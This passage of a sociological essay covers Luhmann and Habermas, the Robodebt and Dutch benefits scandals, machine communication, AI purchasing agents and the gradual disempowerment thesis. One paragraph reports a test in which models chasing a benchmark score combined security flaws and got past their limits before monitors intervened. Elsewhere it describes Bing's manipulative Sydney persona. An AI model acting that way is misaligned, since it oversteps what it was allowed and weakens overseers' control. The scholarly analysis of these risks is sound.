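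Luhmann's argument about steering, as Kjaer explains it, was that each system works at its own pace and that events happening at the same time cannot influence one another. He concluded that the relations between systems are not causal. For example, parliament may pass a law in March, and firms may have changed their methods by the time a court applies it in October. But such a delay shows only that steering is slow and uncertain. Causes normally come before their effects, so the delay is no evidence that the law had no effect.

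Luhmann had a better answer on legitimacy, which Harste summarises as the view that legal procedures may contain the moral substance Habermas hoped for, but nothing guarantees it in advance. In *Quod Omnes Tangit*, a reply to Habermas's legal theory, Luhmann (1996) examined the old maxim that what concerns everyone requires everyone's agreement. Habermas's principle is similar, since it counts a norm as valid only if all those possibly affected could agree to it in rational discussion. Luhmann pointed out that the maxim had applied to relations between guardians who shared responsibility for a ward. This history does not refute Habermas's principle, but it suggests a practical difficulty. No court can collect the agreement of everyone affected, so somebody has to judge on their behalf what they could agree to.

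Kjaer argues that Habermas's and Luhmann's positions moved closer together until Luhmann's death in 1998, and that Habermas's later theory of law can serve as a normative addition to Luhmann's description of society. *System and Life World* (2002) similarly suggests that Habermas left his concept of a system unclear and could improve it by borrowing selectively from Luhmann. Combining the two theories is sensible because Luhmann describes how one ruling leads to another and Habermas gives people grounds for objecting to the rulings, though neither shows how often such objections succeed.

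### Power in families and norms at work

Honneth (1991), in *The Critique of Power*, argues that Habermas's division rests on two fictions, one of which is that organisations run without norms. Managers and officials constantly have to agree on how to do their work and what they may fairly ask of one another. On a hospital ward, for example, no budget or written instruction can settle who should stay late when a colleague's child is ill.

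The other fiction is that the lifeworld is free of power. Habermas discussed power mainly as a medium of the state, so he had little to say about a husband who decides whether his wife may take a job, which requires neither a market nor a bureaucracy. Honneth also rejects one of Habermas's reasons for treating the economy as a system, which is that nobody can survey or intend its overall results. The same is true of culture, since nobody intends how a language or a moral code changes over a century.

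Hans Joas made a related criticism, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that every sphere of life contains "a wealth of different types of action". Fuchs (2026) argues in *Reason and Communication* that work is itself communicative, and that a death threat sent over the internet is communication too, although Habermas would classify it as strategic action.

Scholars disagree about how much Habermas meant to claim. He may have meant only that money and orders ultimately determine what happens in a firm, so that nurses can argue about the rota but the budget decides the outcome. This is more plausible, but it turns his sharp distinction into a difference of degree. The distinction also matters for control, because if organisations depend on their employees' sense of what is right, employees can sometimes resist a bad policy from inside. And if families contain power, moving a decision from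 an office to a family does not by itself give everyone concerned a say in it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a government can continue an unlawful process against its citizens. The main official account is the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by former judge Catherine Holmes.

Australian welfare payments depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. Under Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015 and became largely automated in 2016, the government compared these figures with the earnings recipients had reported. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system divided the annual income evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

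Suppose someone earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other 13. Her annual income was $26,000, so averaging assigned $1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. The system would then treat part of her benefits as an overpayment. Officials had previously used averages mainly to find cases worth checking. Now the recipient had to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old.

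When the Federal Court approved a settlement with the victims in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be lawful. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and it kept averaging because decisions at that level were neither published nor binding. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the commission that she had tried to warn senior managers about false debts. The commonwealth ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not settle whether the scheme was lawful, and the commission found that officials had misled his office.

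Court cases ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, helped Madeleine Masterton sue in 2019, but the government withdrew her debt before a judge could rule. The legal service then brought a second case for Deanna Amato. That September the solicitor-general advised the government that the debts were unlawful. In November ministers stopped relying on averages alone and the government conceded Amato's case. This was more than three years after the automated scheme began and nearly five years after the first legal warning. The government announced refunds in May 2020.

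### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, an allowance covered most of parents' childcare costs, and they paid the rest themselves. The tax authority treated the right to the allowance as all or nothing. For example, parents might owe €2,000 of a €12,000 annual childcare bill. If they could prove that they had paid only €1,500, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 allowance back. According to *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary committee chaired by Chris van Dam, officials labelled many parents as fraudsters over small mistakes and often refused to let them repay in instalments.

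The government at first expected to compensate about 26,000 parents, but it has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. In an early case in 2014, officials stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation for these families and a lawyer inside the tax authority warned that the authority had acted wrongly, but neither the recommendation nor the warning led to a prompt remedy.

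The families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept bringing cases, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they found, and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions. In October 2019, five years after the Eindhoven families lost their allowances, the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading it had upheld for years. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and led the next cabinet. Many parents were still waiting for compensation years later.

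The rule that ruined families in the Dutch case was a legal interpretation, which officials applied and judges upheld. The tax authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that its use of applicants' nationality was discriminatory. Chin and colleagues list the case among the harms of AI systems whose goals conflict with those of the people who deploy them, but this fits only part of what happened. Robodebt needed no AI, since it relied on a data match and a division.

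### Autonomy or unaccountable decisions

Both schemes look autonomous in some respects. Robodebt outlasted several ministers and two changes of prime minister, and probably few of the people involved wanted to collect debts that nobody owed. In the Netherlands, Van Dam's committee blamed parliament for the harsh law, the government for how it carried out the law, and the courts for failing to protect the parents. Officials could point to the judges, who could in turn point to the statute.

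The way the schemes ended counts against strong autonomy. The Council of State dropped its strict reading of an unchanged statute, and later acknowledged that it had kept to that reading for too long. In Australia, ministers stopped the averaging about two months after the solicitor-general's advice, which they could have requested in 2015. The royal commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, knew of advice that the law would have to change and did not ask why his cabinet proposal no longer mentioned it. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

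The fact that Robodebt continued under successive ministers does not establish closure either. The ministers responsible all came from the same coalition, which wanted the savings the scheme promised. As with Durkheim's soldiers, the individuals changed but the kind of person in office did not. A minister from another party might have ended the scheme in 2017 or kept it for the money.

Luhmann's theory explains why a legal objection could change the Australian scheme only once it had become a ruling that later decisions had to follow. Carney's decision did not become such a ruling, and Masterton's case ended before it could produce one. But the legal system did not produce these outcomes by itself, because officials chose not to appeal against Carney's decision and the government chose to drop Masterton's debt.

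Unaccountable decisions by identifiable people therefore explain the two cases better, although official inquiries are likely to favour that explanation because their task is to find out who was responsible. Inquiries also tend to follow schemes that somebody has exposed, so two cases that ended in correction cannot show how many similar processes continue unnoticed.

The inquiries also show why the decisions went unchecked for so long. The errors were visible mostly to claimants, their lawyers and junior staff, who could not change the rule, while the people who could change it saw totals and expected savings. Each claimant saw only her own letter, much as Habermas had described, until lawyers and journalists put the cases together. Elections did not solve this problem. Australian voters in 2016 and 2019, and Dutch voters in 2017, left the leading governing party in office.

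Before Australia automated the process with Robodebt, an official who checked a suspicious case could find that the person owed nothing and close the file. Robodebt removed most of these checks, and with them many of the employees who might have noticed the false debts or refused to pursue them.

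## Whether machines can take the place of people in communication

Robodebt's computers could calculate a debt, but a person still had to read the letter and either pay or object. If, as Luhmann's theory holds, a society consists of communications and minds belong only to its environment, then something other than a human mind might be able to read the letter and respond, which would keep the communications going.

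Operational closure does not settle whether machines can take the place of people, because it leaves open who or what has to be present for one communication to follow another. To conclude that people are dispensable, one must also assume that machines can do what minds have done so far, above all understand.

### Luhmann's suggestion and Baecker's conditions

Luhmann raised the possibility in *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* (1997), his last major work. *Who Qualifies for Communication?* (2011), by the German sociologist Dirk Baecker, reports his idea that communication, so far structurally coupled only to consciousness, might also couple to computers once they learn to take part. Luhmann thought they were unlikely to learn to do so. A participant in communication has to deal with ignorance as well as knowledge, since people ask about things they don't know and sometimes want to keep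 others from finding something out.

This doubt looks weaker now. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) describes AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. The agents messaged one another without being told to cooperate, and they reasoned about whether their own observations were sufficient.

Baecker points out that modern society is unusual in communicating only with human beings, since earlier societies also addressed spirits, gods and animals. He therefore asks what has qualified humans, and gives three answers that do not mention being human:

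- *Independence* means that a participant has its own memories and expectations and can turn away at any moment. A customer who cannot leave the shop is not really bargaining.
- *Self-reference* means that it can distinguish itself from whatever the communication is about. Otherwise it could not decide whether and how to take part.
- *Complexity* means that nobody can see through it completely. The others can only manage their own side of the exchange, drawing on their memory of earlier ones.

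Baecker also suggests that a practical sign of communication is that participants correct their errors when someone points them out. In 2011 he thought computers had probably not reached this stage. Chatbots now routinely correct themselves, although they sometimes change an answer that was right.

Independence is harder to judge. A chatbot can refuse a request, but the company that runs it largely decides which requests it refuses. The same is true of many employees. Baecker requires only a minimum of independence and does not specify that minimum. One could also argue that independence is something participants attribute to one another. Juan (2025) notes in *Reexamining Human Autonomy and Human-Machine Communication in the Age of AI* that Luhmann considered the autonomous individual a social form rather than an essential feature of human beings.

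Baecker also writes in the same article that a social system falters if it has no consciousness to address. Taken literally, this means computers could join people in communication but not replace them. He leaves questions about consciousness to other disciplines, so his conditions do not show that a society of machines alone would be possible.

### Esposito's artificial communication

The Italian sociologist Elena Esposito thinks that machines can take part in communication without resembling minds. *Artificial Communication?* (Esposito, 2017) starts from Luhmann's view that the receiver's understanding completes a communication. If a man waves away a fly and a passer-by takes this for a greeting, communication has occurred, whatever the man was thinking. The sender might therefore be an algorithm that doesn't think.

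People can get information from a device without communicating with it, as when they read the time from a watch without wondering what it meant. Esposito's criterion for communication is *double contingency*, Parsons's term for a situation in which two parties each make their behaviour depend on what the other does, and both know it. For example, a carpet seller names a price according to what he thinks the customer will pay, and her offer depends on what she thinks he will accept. An algorithm has no expectations of this kind, so Esposito asks what could stand in for them.

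Esposito's answer is that the algorithm draws on other people. A child who plays with a toy robot mostly gets back her own ideas, whereas a search engine gives its user other people's. Google's original method ranked a page by how many other pages linked to it and how highly those pages ranked, regardless of its content. Each link recorded a choice somebody had made for their own reasons. The result responds to the user's query and may surprise her, although no single person composed it. Esposito calls this *virtual double contingency*. She defines *artificial communication* as communication involving an algorithm that someone has built to act as a communication partner, in which the user does not communicate with the person who built it.

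In 2017 Esposito wrote that Google's algorithms apparently communicate with their users. In *Answer engines and other communication partners* (2026), she instead held that people communicate *through* a search engine with the people who wrote the pages it finds, but communicate *with* a language model, because it writes the answer itself. The model still depends on people, who wrote its training data, write the prompts, and adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning. These influences can conflict. For example, an image generator that developers had tuned to represent different races evenly produced pictures of dark-skinned Nazi officials.

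How much a machine needs from people varies with the task. Esposito's main example in 2017 was AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly from human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves no human would have chosen. She concluded that an algorithm cannot generate possibilities that its data do not already imply. Later in 2017, however, a successor called AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, given only the rules, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. It could learn this way because the rules of Go determine who has won. But whether a delivery of flour is "of good quality" depends on how millers, bakers and judges use those words, which a program cannot learn by playing against itself.

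Esposito's theory therefore gives machines a large part in communication, but she has shown at most that the speaker doesn't need to think. She says that communication cannot proceed without thinking people, because somebody has to listen.

### Whether language models make sense of anything

Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, ask whether a language model is a closed system that makes sense of what it processes. For Luhmann, making sense means selecting one possibility while others remain in view. Their criterion is *re-entry*, which requires a system to apply the distinction between itself and its environment within its own operations. A woman who hears a noise at night does this when she asks herself whether it came from the street or she imagined it. Her immune system also distinguishes her own cells from invaders but does not observe itself doing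 so.

By this criterion, Zönnchen and colleagues conclude that language models compute but do not make sense. A model may write "Is this step correct?" while solving a problem, but they regard this as the most plausible next piece of text, not as a question the model asks itself. They still agree with Esposito that a model can be a communication partner, because the people who read its output make sense of it. They doubt language models will ever achieve re-entry, but don't rule it out.

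Zönnchen and colleagues also describe a possible first step, in which a model would assess whether its output was plausible and change its processing in response. Many models now check a draft answer, find a mistake and try a different approach, which looks much the same from outside. If Zönnchen and colleagues replied that this is still only text prediction, that would prove little on its own, just as describing the woman's brain cells would not show that she wasn't wondering about the noise. Their criterion concerns what happens inside the model, and there is no agreed way to test for it.

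In *Os sistemas computacionais baseados nas premissas da teoria dos sistemas sociais*, Marchesi (2025), a Brazilian state attorney, asks instead whether computational systems form a social system of their own, using Luhmann's definition of communication as the criterion. By this criterion, computers that only spread other systems' communications are tools, but those that themselves produce the difference between information, utterance and understanding may be communication systems.

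Marchesi compares five theorists without choosing between them. Besides Esposito and Baecker, they are Sergio Pignuoli Ocampo, André Reichel and Jesper Tække. Pignuoli Ocampo considers digital communication ordinary communication under new technical conditions and denies that it forms a separate system. Reichel thinks technology does form a system, with the code "works/fails", but not a social one. Tække expects algorithms to replace law, science, the economy and the other function systems as the basis on which society is divided, with AI at the centre. All five start from Luhmann's concepts, so their disagreement suggests that the concepts do not determine the answer.

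### Asymmetric communication

Luhmann's definition does not consider who has to answer for what someone says. Fenoglio (2026) makes this the main issue in *Asymmetric Communication*, drawing on the American philosopher Robert Brandom's view that anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment. If a neighbour says the bridge is open and it turns out to be closed, people can ask her why she said so and trust her less next time.

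Fenoglio argues that a conversation with a language model lacks this on one side, and he defines the asymmetry by three conditions: only the human receiver decides whether an output is correct, only humans are accountable for what follows from it, and it has standing only if people take it up. He concludes that models contribute to the circulation of messages but never take on commitments, and that greater capability will not change this. He applies the same view to exchanges between machines. If no human reads, takes up or acts on such an exchange, it may have effects, but it has no standing as communication.

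The condition about accountability is convincing at present, since nobody can usefully fine a language model. But this depends on institutions, which can change. Courts hold companies to their promises, even though companies have no minds, because legislators gave them that standing. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines similar standing, but he rules out that a model could acquire it merely by becoming more capable. If he is right, such a change would have to begin with a human decision.

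People can be accountable for a machine without controlling it. In a test that OpenAI reported in July 2026, models pursuing a benchmark score combined security flaws in ways nobody had foreseen and got past their intended limits before human monitors stepped in. Fenoglio uses the case to argue that people had set the goal and remained responsible, even though their supervision had not kept up with the models. Esposito (2025), in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, calls fears of rebelling machines groundless because algorithms have no desires. This is less reassuring than it seems, because models can exceed their limits while pursuing a goal that people gave them.

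### Two purchasing agents

Suppose a bakery uses an AI agent to buy its flour. The manager has told it to keep enough in stock and to pay no more than $600 a tonne. The agent contacts a mill, whose own agent may not sell below $520. Neither agent has been given the other's limit. The mill's agent quotes $580 and writes that this is its best price. The bakery's agent offers $550, mentioning a cheaper supplier, and they settle on ten tonnes at $560. The flour arrives and the bakery's agent pays $5,600, without anyone at either company having read any of the messages.

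Programs that bargain for people are not a new idea. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) recalls that researchers designed special languages in which such programs could ask, inform and negotiate, based on the philosophical theory of speech acts. Engineers still define the subject broadly. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) counts an exchange as agent communication if at least one party is an agent and the exchange can be traced back to a user's instruction. The social theories are stricter:

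| Account | Do the messages about the flour count as communication? |
|---|---|
| *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* | Yes, because the manager's instruction started the exchange |
| Baecker | Perhaps, if the agents are independent enough |
| Marchesi | Only if the agents themselves distinguish information, utterance and understanding |
| Esposito | Not between the agents alone, because neither of them thinks |
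| Zönnchen and colleagues | Not between the agents alone, because neither makes sense of the messages |
| Fenoglio | Not until people take up the result |

Double contingency, at least, seems to be present. *Governance by Design* (2026), which applies Parsons's theory to societies of AI agents, argues that the concept fits them directly because each agent's behaviour depends on what it expects of the other. It adds that governing agents depends on whether they respond differently to institutional constraints and does not require them to be conscious. The two flour agents also deal with ignorance in both ways Luhmann mentioned, since each tries to discover the other's limit and conceals its own.

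One can also argue from Luhmann's definition that the agents understand each other. When the mill's agent writes that $580 is its best price, the bakery's agent treats the claim as a bargaining move rather than a fact, and makes a lower offer. It has therefore responded differently to the message's content and to the act of sending it, which is the distinction Luhmann called understanding. On his account, the next reply is the only evidence of understanding, and the lower offer is consistent with understanding.

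Anyone who denies that the agent understood must therefore appeal to something besides the exchange. Esposito appeals to thought, Zönnchen and colleagues to re-entry, and Fenoglio to responsibility. These may be good reasons, but the first two concern what happens inside a participant, which Luhmann placed outside communication. A follower of Luhmann can either accept the agents as participants or admit that Luhmann's theory always relied on something about human minds that its definition of communication omits.

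Whichever they choose, the mill has $5,600 and can pay a farmer with it. If the agents' messages were not communication, a good deal of business now takes place between communications, and a sociologist who studies only communications will miss it. Fenoglio could reasonably say that the deal gains standing when a baker unloads the flour, but the contract is already in force by then, and the baker had no part in setting the price.

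### Whom the contract binds

The contract binds the bakery and the mill. Neither agent owns anything or can be sued. In the United States, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual has reviewed its terms. If the bakery's agent had ordered a hundred tonnes by mistake, the bakery might owe $56,000 for flour it had nowhere to store. It could argue that the mill must have noticed the error, but a court would have to decide who had noticed what.

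Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program had sold ether at about 250 times its market price, with no person involved in the trades. The exchange cancelled them, and the firm sued and won. To decide whether the firm had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges asked what its programmer had known and believed, because the program only followed his fixed rules. This approach doesn't work well for the flour agents, because nobody wrote down the offers they would make and the engineers who trained the underlying model probably don't know the mill exists.

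The law thus still holds companies to their agents' promises and, where a rule depends on a state of mind, it considers a person's. This ensures that someone bears the loss, but not that this person could have prevented it. The manager has some control in advance because she can limit her agent to orders of twenty tonnes, but she will have little during the negotiation if the agents agree on a deal within seconds.

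### What still depends on people

With no people left, the two agents could still agree on next week's flour, but they could not go on for long, because power stations would soon begin to fail and nobody would drive the lorry or buy the bread. The case shows that one exchange, or a series of them, can take place without people, but it does not show that an economy could do without them.

The remaining forms of dependence differ in how much influence they give people. The law matters because the mill sends flour before it has the money, knowing that a court could make the bakery pay. Legislators could require a human signature on every order above $5,000, which would make the $5,600 deal wait for the manager. Ownership gives more direct control. The bakery's owners can cut off the agent's access to the bank account tomorrow, if they know what it is doing and can still buy flour another way.

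The training text gives people much less influence than its importance suggests. The agents can haggle because millions of people have written letters, contracts and complaints, and Esposito is right that the models could not work without this text. But those people have already written it. Most do not know that they contributed, and some are dead. Future models may need new text to keep up with new products and laws, but the current agents could still order flour if everyone stopped writing today.

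The agents need electricity continuously, as the judge in Luhmann's court needs food. Electricity is not part of any message, but no message can be sent without it. The agents therefore depend on the engineers who keep the power stations running. These engineers can still withhold their work by going on strike, whereas the people who wrote the training text have already done theirs.

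## What happens to institutions that no longer need human work

If machines could run power stations as well as engineers do, a strike by the engineers would achieve nothing, even if they kept every legal right they have today. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies, arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, even if no AI system ever seizes power or disobeys an order.

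### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned partly through explicit acts, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or buying from its rival. The rest is *implicit alignment*, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes, spending or consent. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated even if they never vote on it.

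The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They serve people partly because of explicit acts and partly because they depend on people.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, institutions depend less on people, and explicit acts lose force too.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
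5. When one institution stops serving people, it makes others more likely to do the same.
6. If enough of them drift together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case they will be unable to keep themselves alive.

Other explicit acts would become less effective in the same way as the engineers' strike. A boycott, for example, matters less to a company that sells mainly to other companies.

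Most people could lose their influence long before any institution could run without human beings. If a port replaces 5,000 dockers with machines and 50 engineers, it still needs people, and each engineer may have more leverage than any docker had, but the dockers have lost theirs.

Parts of this argument appeared in earlier work. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that machine learning would help institutions achieve whatever they can measure, so that a police force might reduce reported crime rather than actual crime. In 2021 Andrew Critch described "robust agent-agnostic processes", which lead to the same outcome whichever agents take part, an idea similar to closure. He and Stuart Russell later imagined a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to trade with one another because it is quicker, until none of them has a reason to make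 things for people. Kulveit and colleagues add the account of implicit alignment and the claim that its loss in one institution would spread to others.

### Why institutions would adopt AI anyway

This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it. A company that has people check every decision pays more and acts more slowly than a rival that doesn't, so whatever one company does, the other has a reason to stop checking, as with the two shops that opened on Sundays. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while an accountant takes years to train. Employers must pay human workers a minimum wage and contribute to their social security, but they owe nothing comparable for a machine. Expectations add to the pressure, because if students believe machines will soon do the accounts, fewer of them will study accountancy,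 and companies will then need the machines more.

States face a similar choice. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that a country's power used to depend on its wealth and the size of its population. AI changes this by "turning capital into labor", so a country with more advanced chips could outcompete one with more workers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, rulers have a further motive to replace human officials with AI, because an AI official that stays under control does not take bribes, build a following or refuse an order for reasons of conscience.

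*Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how people might lose control. In its scenario, the first companies and politicians to adopt AI gain from it, which encourages their competitors to do the same. Later, a board overrules its AI's strategy and the share price collapses because the AI's strategy was much better. Officials discover that they don't understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change it. The board and the officials still have the authority to decide otherwise, but it has become hard to use without causing damage.

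The cost of human oversight depends on the case. A bank that lets software approve small loans and has people review only the largest may lose very little to a fully automated rival. The argument holds only if oversight is costly in most of the decisions that matter, and Kulveit and colleagues assert this more than they show it.

### The economy

A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because someone pays her to work. In the United States, according to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share has stayed "remarkably stable" at around 60 per cent for over a century. If AI did the work, wages would disappear, and consumers would lose their power to direct production unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

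The figure for consumer spending is still about right, at roughly 68 per cent of GDP in 2024, but it is a poor measure of how well an economy serves people. *Shares of gross domestic product*, a FRED data table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the share at nearly 82 per cent in 1932, when Americans were poor and investment had collapsed. It fell below 54 per cent in 1942, as the government bought arms. Workers still had bargaining power then, because the government needed them more than ever.

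The claim about labour's share of income no longer holds. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports official figures of 63.9 per cent in early 2000 and 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, gives a figure of 65 per cent for the early 1950s. Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which that share is below half. These series cover different parts of the economy and treat the self-employed differently, so their levels are not comparable with the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues cite, but the fall of eleven points since 2000 is within a single series.

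AI cannot explain most of this fall, which began long before AI could do much office work. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. The fall also weakens one step in the argument, because consumer spending was slightly higher as a share of GDP in 2024 than in 2000, even though labour's share had dropped. Households also live on dividends, pensions, government benefits and borrowing, so consumers as a group can keep their spending power long after workers have begun to lose theirs. But dividends go to far fewer people than wages do, so spending comes to reflect what fewer people want.

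The production web suggests how an economy could turn away from consumers and still have buyers for what it produces. Companies can reinvest all their profits in chips, power stations and more companies, as long as the owners don't insist on taking the money out. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that almost all economic activity could eventually serve the operation of AI systems, while GDP figures remained excellent throughout.

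### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and beliefs as competing variants that have so far needed people to carry them. A useful recipe or a good way of settling quarrels spreads because it helps the people who adopt it. A ruinous belief eventually destroys its carriers, which limits how much harm it can do. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief in circulation even if it was ruining people.

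In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, defensive and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and these texts became part of the training data for later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

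This part of the argument is the hardest to assess because culture shapes what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, so one cannot simply compare it with their wishes. They also fear that harmful beliefs will no longer be limited by the damage they do to the communities that hold them, but that limit was already weak. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries without destroying their communities, and the custom ended largely because people explicitly campaigned against it. If AI companions and news services come to influence what people think is worth campaigning for, that may be a greater loss than the loss of the old limit.

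### The state

Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and mostly obey the law without being forced. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed rulers to share power. A state that wanted a skilled workforce had to build schools, and one that wanted a willing army had to offer its soldiers something. Their co-author David Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us".

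AI could make governments less dependent on people in three ways. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, the government loses a reason to invest in people's skills. If machines do the work of police and soldiers, nobody can refuse to fire. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government and the security forces let them pass. The regime fell within weeks. Autonomous weapons would hold fire in such a situation only if someone had built them to. Finally, if AI drafts and interprets the law, officials lose the discretion to spare someone a senseless penalty, as Australian officials could before the automated Robodebt scheme.

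Elections might continue even if institutions no longer need human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even how to interpret existing ones. Duvenaud thinks this would improve government at first, since politicians already depend on human advisers and AI advisers may well be better.

### How a loss in one domain spreads

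Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can influence one another for harm as easily as for good, so the state may not restrain the economy, and public opinion may not restrain the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking.

They also argue that solving the problem in one place can move it elsewhere. Suppose AI has taken most jobs, and a government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen an income. The citizens now depend on the government for their income, but the government no longer depends on them for revenue. If it later wants to cut the payments or punish a troublesome region, the citizens have little they can withhold in response. The companies that pay the taxes have much more leverage, and can use it to ask for laws that suit them.

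Tobacco also illustrates how links between institutions, if they are neutral, can spread a recovery as well as damage. Smoking fell from about 42 per cent of American adults in 1965 to about 12 per cent in 2022, because doctors, courts and legislators eventually worked against the industry and manners changed. But the recovery took half a century and started from institutions that the industry had not captured. The danger Kulveit and colleagues describe is greatest if the economy, culture and the state all weaken together, because people would then have nowhere to start a recovery.

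### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever while the cultures remain marginal. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich by every usual measure.

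An example with invented numbers shows how the first can turn into the second. Suppose households own 90 per cent of all wealth, and the rest belongs to AI-run companies whose profits never reach households. After spending, households' wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and the companies' wealth by 10 per cent. After fifty years, households are more than four times as rich as before, but their share of all wealth has fallen to 25 per cent.

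Households can buy much more of anything that factories can produce in any quantity, but the supply of land is fixed. If the price of land rises in line with total wealth, it becomes nearly sixteen times as expensive, and households' wealth would buy only 28 per cent as much of it as before. A family that owns its home can stay there, but a family that rents may have to leave. The same applies to energy or water if these become scarce. How much people can afford of anything in fixed supply depends on their share of total wealth, even if their own wealth has grown.

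Duvenaud expects a long and pleasant first phase, in which services become cheap and people enjoy their "luxury apartments". He expects the danger to come later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or power runs short. He imagines that the government or others in the economy might then consider it selfish for a few people to occupy an acre that could support millions of digital minds.

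### Evidence from states that live on oil

The argument rests on the premise that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues support this with *rentier states*, which get much of their income from outside sources such as oil and so have less need to tax their citizens. They discuss the example only briefly, but political scientists have been testing the idea for about 25 years.

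In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income. He suggested three reasons. Oil-rich governments can tax little and spend freely, which weakens public demand for a say in government. They can also afford more police and soldiers. And oil wealth does not draw people into the industrial and service jobs that tend to make them politically active. Only the first reason closely matches implicit alignment.

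Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors struck oil there in 1938. Kevin Tsui (2011) therefore studied oil discoveries, which depend partly on geology. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly the amount Iraq originally had, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after three decades.

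Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Some results even linked greater reliance to more democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that studying the whole period together obscures a change in oil's effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit, but then many governments nationalised their oil. They found that oil wealth made a transition to democracy less likely after about 1980.

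Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes (2015) found that oil helps dictatorships survive mainly by protecting them from rival groups of would-be dictators, perhaps because it pays for larger armies. If they are right, citizens' loss of leverage as taxpayers may matter less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

There is moderate evidence that oil money, once a government controls it, helps keep an existing autocracy in power. There is much less evidence that it brings down established democracies. Norway struck oil in 1969 and is still a democracy, though it also still taxes its citizens heavily. The difference between autocracies and democracies matters here because many of the countries adopting AI fastest are rich democracies.

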